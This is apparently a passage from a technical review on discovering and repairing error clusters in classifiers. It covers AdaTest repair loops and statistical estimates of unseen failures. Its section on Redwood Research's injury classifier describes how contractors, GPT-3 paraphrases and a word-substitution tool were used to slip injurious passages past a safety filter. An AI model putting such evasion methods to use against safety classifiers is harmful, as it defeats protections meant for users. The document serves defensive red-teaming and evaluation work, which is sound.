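Researchers disagree about whether programs or people should lead the search for clusters. Supporters of automatic discovery point out that people can't read every error and tend to look where they already expect problems. Bissoto and colleagues provide some evidence for this. A conventional analysis by sex, age, race and other recorded attributes found accuracies of 80% to 94%, while the discovery method's groups ranged from 61% to 92%. Several of the discovered groups had no clear explanation even in a dataset with more than 80 recorded attributes, so a person would have struggled to guess them. The comparison favours the discovery method, though, because that method uses the model's predictions to form groups. A group that nobody can describe is also difficult to test on new patients.

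The case for human-led search is that a person can form a specific idea and revise it as results come in. The topics that people found with AdaVision had much higher failure rates on new images than Domino's captions did. In the main check by Johnson and colleagues, only about half the descriptions were correct. But that study gave people a fixed set of 20 photographs, and several participants wanted to see more examples or test their descriptions. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on untested descriptions of slices than against using programs to find candidate slices.

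Recent evaluations suggest that results depend heavily on the automatic search method. Stringham and colleagues first identified school subjects and mathematical skills where language models often failed, then checked whether automatic methods could rediscover them. Giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common scored 3.6 out of 5 on average, where 4 is a strong match. An earlier method that groups embeddings scored 2.9. The score rewards finding the known weaknesses but does not penalise false ones, so the higher-scoring method might also report more false clusters.

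*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses false clusters more directly. Its program has a language model propose conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It then scores how well each image region fits the condition and keeps the condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves, a test that "very distant cars" failed. The program proposed 102 slices, and 74% of them corresponded to weaknesses that experts had identified. These covered 90% of the experts' list. HiBug2, which combines simple tags, produced 3,666 slices, and 36% of them corresponded to known weaknesses.

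This benchmark favours weaknesses that people can put into words. Three researchers wrote the list of weaknesses after studying the detectors' errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to it. The researchers then replaced the detectors' other errors with correct answers, so a method could not get credit for finding a cluster that they had missed. Benchmarks with planted faults have a similar limitation.

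Even so, the results support dividing the work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that conditions based on a language model's general knowledge did much better than those drawn from the images, and that using both did best. They expect discovery at scale to need closer cooperation between programs and people. A program can search thousands of inputs for candidates and collect the full slice for each one, while a person decides what the slice means and whether the labels are right. We don't yet know how much of the search should be led by people. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same classifier, data and number of labels, then count how many of the clusters each finds still have high error rates on fresh inputs.

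## Does retraining remove a cluster, and how much remains unfound?

Retraining a classifier on examples from an error cluster usually corrects most of the errors in that cluster but can create new ones nearby. It also does little about clusters nobody has found. An auditor can estimate how many errors those clusters contain, but only from randomly chosen inputs, which an adaptive search doesn't provide.

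### The usual repair

To remove a cluster, a developer collects inputs from it, labels them correctly and trains the classifier further on them, which is called fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data usually includes some of the original training data so that the classifier doesn't lose what it learned before. The developer then tests the new version on members of the cluster that weren't used in training, on neighbouring inputs and on ordinary data. The neighbouring inputs should include some that look like members of the cluster but need the opposite label.

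To see why, suppose that 160 of the 200 comments about deafness in the earlier example are harmless and 40 mock deaf people. A repair that used only harmless comments might have this effect on unseen comments:

| Comments about deafness | Number | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 160 | 76 | 8 |
| Mocking | 40 | 4 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 32 |

The slice's error rate falls from 40% to 16%, and accuracy on all 10,000 test comments rises from 95% to 95.5%. But the filter now misses 60% of the mockery, up from 10%, because it has learned to pass almost any comment that mentions deafness.

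Repairs can also be incomplete, like the one Dixon and colleagues made to Jigsaw's early model. They can improve some scores and lower others, as OpenAI's synthetic examples did.

### Repairing, testing again and repairing again

Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a sentiment model on failures found with AdaTest, and it overcorrected. The training examples included neutral statements it had wrongly called negative, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". Afterwards, the model often labelled even strongly worded sentences about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Labelling everything about immigration neutral fits such examples perfectly and is simpler than learning which statements express an opinion.

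The proposed solution is a debugging loop. After each repair, the developer searches the same topic again with AdaTest, adds the new failures to the training data and retrains. In the immigration example, the next round exposed the mislabelled opinions, and training on them corrected the model in both directions. A model may still fail on a related statement such as "I have a work visa", which another round can reveal.

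Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this loop with a single repair. They used the sentiment model, a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and existing CheckList tests sorted by topic. A topic counted as failing if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. Before any repair, 11 of 39 sentiment topics and 22 of 53 question topics failed.

The experiment used two sets of training examples for six failing topics per model. One set had 50 CheckList examples per topic. The other was built by starting from five examples and running the loop until new failures became hard to find. This took an average of 3.8 rounds for sentiment and 2.8 for questions, and produced about 56 and 42 examples per topic, respectively.

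AdaTest's loop usually repaired the topics it trained on, and some others, without breaking any. Training on CheckList examples often made other topics fail. AdaTest's more varied sentences may explain part of the difference, but training on only its first round also tended to break other topics, so the later rounds seem to matter.

A single round can miss errors. The question model was trained to treat pairs such as how to become "more patient" and how to become "less irritable" as the same question. It then also treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent. No existing test covered this mistake, so only another search revealed it.

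| Accuracy on | Before repair | CheckList examples | AdaTest loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ordinary data | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Questions, harder data from another source | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary data | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder data from another source | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Each of the two repairs lowers the score on ordinary questions by less than one point, so a developer who tested only on those would have no reason to prefer either. On the harder questions, one repair loses 11.5 points and the other gains 9.4.

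The loop also worked for a company team whose model finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. Teaching the model to recognise "the experiment will be run next week" as a task made it wrongly flag "the event will be attended by the dean", an error the next round corrected. After one person had spent about three hours on this, the model's F1 on two new datasets was about 77, up from 51 and 54. The team's earlier repair, which used examples from the same language model without the loop, had reached 66.

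A failure that goes into the training data can no longer serve as a test. This matters little when AdaTest can produce more failures within minutes, but a developer with a small, expensive test set should keep part of every cluster out of training.

### How much of the gain comes from the cluster's examples?

A fair test of a repair needs a control, like the version that Dixon and colleagues trained with random passages. Gao and colleagues repaired ViT-H/14, the large image classifier that people had tested with AdaVision, by fine-tuning it on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 discovered groups. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same six kinds of object.

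| Accuracy on | Before | Ordinary images added | Images from the groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen images from the groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Images of the same groups from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Contrasting groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, the original test data | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The repair removed about two thirds of the errors in the discovered groups, with no loss on ImageNet. But ordinary images produced more than half of the improvement, 9.9 of the 18.6 points. These images came from the same collection as those in the first row, so the classifier may have improved partly by adapting to that collection.

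The contrasting groups test for overcorrection. For example, the classifier had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, a clear soup, so Gao and colleagues checked whether it still recognised consommé. Accuracy on 19 such groups did not fall. But this was a single round on a few objects, and they caution that smaller models may forget more during a repair like this.

Later studies also found that targeted data helped more than random data, though by varying amounts. In *HiBug2*, adding 500 images from a classifier's weakest slices raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. For a model that locates objects, the score rose from 65.1 to 68.3 with the targeted images and to only 65.5 with random ones. Yu and colleagues repaired two image classifiers and found that data chosen from the error slice helped most with each classifier's worst-performing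 group.

A developer can sometimes repair a cluster without collecting new data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues verified that an object detector performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, then gave such images more weight in training. This improved bicycle detection more than ordinary fine-tuning on all the training images with bicycles did. They measured detection across all bicycles, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain was on the partly hidden ones.

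In the most relevant recent work on text, *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first measured how unevenly Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, detects hate against different groups. Its F1 was 92.8 on texts about Christians and 63.5 on texts about straight people. They then had eight language models write texts about 34 groups in the voices of many invented speakers, and had six automatic judges label the texts.

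They chose about 67,000 training examples from these, half hateful and half harmless for each group, so that a group's name did not predict the label. Training Llama 3.1 8B on them raised its average F1 on four other datasets from 70.7 to 78.4.

Training on all 34 groups improved detectors on their weakest groups more than training on each weak group alone. The full set is also much larger, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that covering more groups helped beyond the effect of having more data. This suggests that developers should not repair one group at a time. The judges could have passed on their own mistakes, since their labels matched the majority of three human annotators on only 87% of 400 sampled texts.

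Repairs may also work less well on inputs that differ more from the examples used to make them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) report that a filter trained on variants of one example per type of attack reduced the success rate of those types by 99.6%, and that of altered forms by 93.6%.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The studies described so far repaired known clusters. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to eliminate a classifier's failures altogether. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they worked on a system that continues stories. A language model proposes the next sentence, and a classifier blocks any sentence that introduces a physical injury to a character. A failure is an injurious sentence that the classifier lets through.

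They trained a first version on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction, then ran three rounds of attack and retraining:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier considered safe, which added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. People labelled the paraphrases that the classifier let through, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904 examples.

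In each round, the new examples replaced an equal number of ordinary ones, so any improvement could not come from having more data.

| Measure | First version | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
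| Harmless passages blocked in the same test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The retrained classifier took about twice as long to fool. Without the tool, the 95% interval for the ratio was 1.5 to 3.5. Its failures also seemed less blatant. One researcher rated ten passages per version without knowing which version each had fooled, and the worst passage that fooled the final version only implied that a character's father had died.

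Passages that caused errors in the final version caused them almost as often in the earlier versions, so the three rounds had mostly left existing weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones. In the immigration example, by contrast, the repair itself caused the new errors.

The doubling may overstate how much safer the classifier became. It could have learned to recognise the style of these contractors' examples. When the researchers attacked it themselves with the same tool but different tactics, they found more blatant failures, including direct injuries.

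### Rare failures that are easy to find

A classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages in a random test, a measured miss rate of 0.08%, yet a contractor with the right tool could find a failure in under half an hour. The results are compatible because the random test contains each kind of passage only as often as it occurs in the stories, while a contractor can write any kind.

Suppose there are 50 unusual ways of describing an injury, each appearing in one of every 100,000 injurious passages, and the classifier misses every passage that uses one. Together they add 0.05 percentage points to the miss rate, or about one miss in a test of 2,447 injurious passages. But anyone who discovers one of the 50 can use it to write as many passages that the classifier misses as they like.

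The low miss rate also depended on a very low threshold. For the random test, Ziegler and colleagues had the classifier block any passage to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, so it blocked a quarter of all harmless passages. That rate would make a comment filter unusable, but a story generator can propose another sentence.

The test also could not have shown whether retraining helped with ordinary stories. Halving the miss rate would have reduced the expected number of misses from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting such a change reliably would take roughly 56,000 injurious passages, or 2.3 million random ones, since only 2.4% of the passages in the test were injurious.

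The random test is the better guide if people write inputs without thinking about the classifier, but the search time is better if some of them want to get past it.

### What zero failures can show

An auditor who tests n random inputs and finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

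(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 100 tests find no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. If 10,000 tests find none, the limit falls to 0.03%. For n tests, the limit is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. Redwood's classifier could therefore have missed up to about 0.26% of injurious passages.

The same rule can be used to check a repair. If the retrained classifier gets all of 30 fresh members of the cluster right, its error rate in the cluster is probably below 10%. Showing that the rate has fallen below 1% would take about 300 fresh members, all classified correctly.

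The limit applies to the average over everything the auditor sampled. An auditor could find no errors in ten thousand random comments even if the filter misjudges every comment from a group that writes 0.03% of all comments. On a site with ten million comments a day, the filter would then make 3,000 errors a day with a shared cause.

### Estimating the share of unseen clusters

When a random sample does contain failures, the auditor can sort them into clusters and look at how many clusters appear only once. Suppose a filter gets 60 of 1,200 random comments wrong, and the errors fall into 12 clusters:

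| Failures in the cluster | 20 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of clusters seen once by the number of failures:

Share of future failures in unseen clusters ≈ 6 / 60 = 10%

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* credits this kind of estimate to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who invented it as part of their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The reasoning is to leave out each of the 60 failures in turn and check whether its cluster still appears among the other 59. It does for 54 of them, but not for the six in clusters of one. Each failure therefore had, on average, a 10% chance of coming from a cluster that the rest of the sample had missed, and the next random failure should have about the same chance.

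If a cluster accounts for a share q of all failures, the chance of seeing it exactly once among n sampled failures is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all clusters and dividing by n gives Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected share of failures in clusters that a sample of n − 1 would miss.

Here the filter errs on 5% of comments, so unseen clusters would account for errors on about 0.5% of comments, or 5,000 a day on a site with a million comments a day. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 60 failures. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0% to 20% for the share of errors that belong to unseen clusters.

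The number of unseen clusters is even less certain. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, which applies methods for counting animal species to software testing, uses an estimate called Chao1:

Total clusters ≈ clusters seen + (n − 1)/n × (clusters seen once)² / (2 × clusters seen twice)

In the example, this is 12 + 59/60 × 36/4, or about 21, so about nine clusters would be missing. If three clusters, rather than two, had appeared twice, the estimate would be about 18. Statisticians usually treat this estimate as a minimum. There may be many missing clusters, but together they should cause only about a tenth of the failures.

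Both estimates depend on how the auditor groups the errors, and splitting broad clusters into narrow ones raises them by creating more clusters of one. An isolated mistake also counts as a cluster of one, as does a correct prediction that looks wrong because its input is mislabeled. The auditor should therefore check the labels first, then test new inputs similar to each single failure to see whether it belongs to a larger cluster.

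A comment can belong to several clusters at once, such as one about deafness and another about sarcasm. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the same problem in software, where one test can run many pieces of code for the first time. In its invented example, 100 tests leave 1,021 pieces of code that have run only once. Good–Turing then gives a probability of 10.2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

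They instead count the tests that ran at least one such piece of code. Only three did, so the estimate becomes 3%. In experiments on real programs, this reduced the estimate's typical error to a fifth of what it had been. An auditor can likewise count the failures that belong to at least one cluster seen only once.

### Why an adaptive search breaks these estimates

The derivations assume that every failure is an independent random draw. In an adaptive search, the failures depend on one another, and the number of clusters seen only once mainly reflects the auditor's search habits.

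Suppose an auditor uses AdaTest and keeps testing each new cluster until finding five failures in it. After 60 failures, the auditor has 12 clusters with five failures each. Because no cluster has exactly one failure, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of failures in unseen clusters is 0%. Another auditor testing the same classifier could move on after the first failure in each cluster, and would then have 60 clusters with one failure each and an estimate of 100%.

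The 3/n rule fails for a similar reason. If 300 adaptive tests about immigration produce no failures, the classifier may be very reliable on that subject, or the search may have drifted towards easy sentences. Either way, the 300 tests can't give an upper limit on the error rate for real comments.

Software testers have measured the problem in fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018) found that the species estimates worked reasonably well on six programs, even with an adaptive tool. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied adaptive searches more closely and found that estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search moves towards it. A tester who trusted the old estimates might have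 to search many times longer to reach the intended level of risk.

Corrected estimates exist for software, where a tool can record exactly which code each input runs, but there is no such record for a classifier's error clusters. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives a limit on how many random tests are worth running on a program. Using this limit requires knowing the number of things to cover, such as the program's branches, and it does not apply to testing guided by feedback.

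### Running both and deciding when to stop

The auditor can combine the two methods as long as the random sample stays separate from the search:

1. Draw a random sample of real inputs, with its size fixed in advance, and have people label it without seeing the classifier's verdicts.
2. Run the adaptive search without looking at the sample, and confirm each suspected cluster on fresh inputs.
3. Compare the failures in the random sample with the written descriptions of the confirmed clusters.
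4. Use the failures that fit no description as seeds for further searches.
5. After a repair, draw a new random sample, or reuse the old one if none of it has influenced the repair.

The third step measures what the search missed. Suppose the search had found the clusters that have 20, 10 and 7 failures in the earlier sample. These account for 37 of the 60 failures, so the other 23 (38%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 51%) lie outside the known clusters. Thirteen of those 23 belong to a single cluster that the search overlooked. Once the auditor adds all the sample's clusters to the list, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 10% of future failures will still fall outside it, or fewer if the search also found clusters that don't appear in the sample.

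The search can find rare clusters that the random sample would probably miss. If one comment in 50,000 belongs to a cluster, a random sample of 1,200 comments has about a 2% chance of including one from it. A good classifier also makes so few errors that finding them by random sampling takes a very large sample. At the miss rate measured for Redwood's classifier, collecting 60 misses would take about three million random passages.

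The time since the last discovery is an unreliable guide to when to stop searching. In one of Böhme's examples, a tool was looking for new paths through an image-reading program. After 12 hours, it had found its latest path 18 minutes earlier, and after 24 hours, only 31 seconds earlier, so a tester judging by these times would continue. Yet the estimated number of inputs needed to find another path had risen from about 142,000 to 1.3 million, and the tool had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach. Six more days of testing added about two percentage points.

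The auditor can decide in advance how many errors per day in unseen clusters are acceptable, and stop random sampling when the estimate falls to that number. The auditor can judge the search better by the average time new testers with different backgrounds and tactics take to find another confirmed cluster than by the time since the last discovery.
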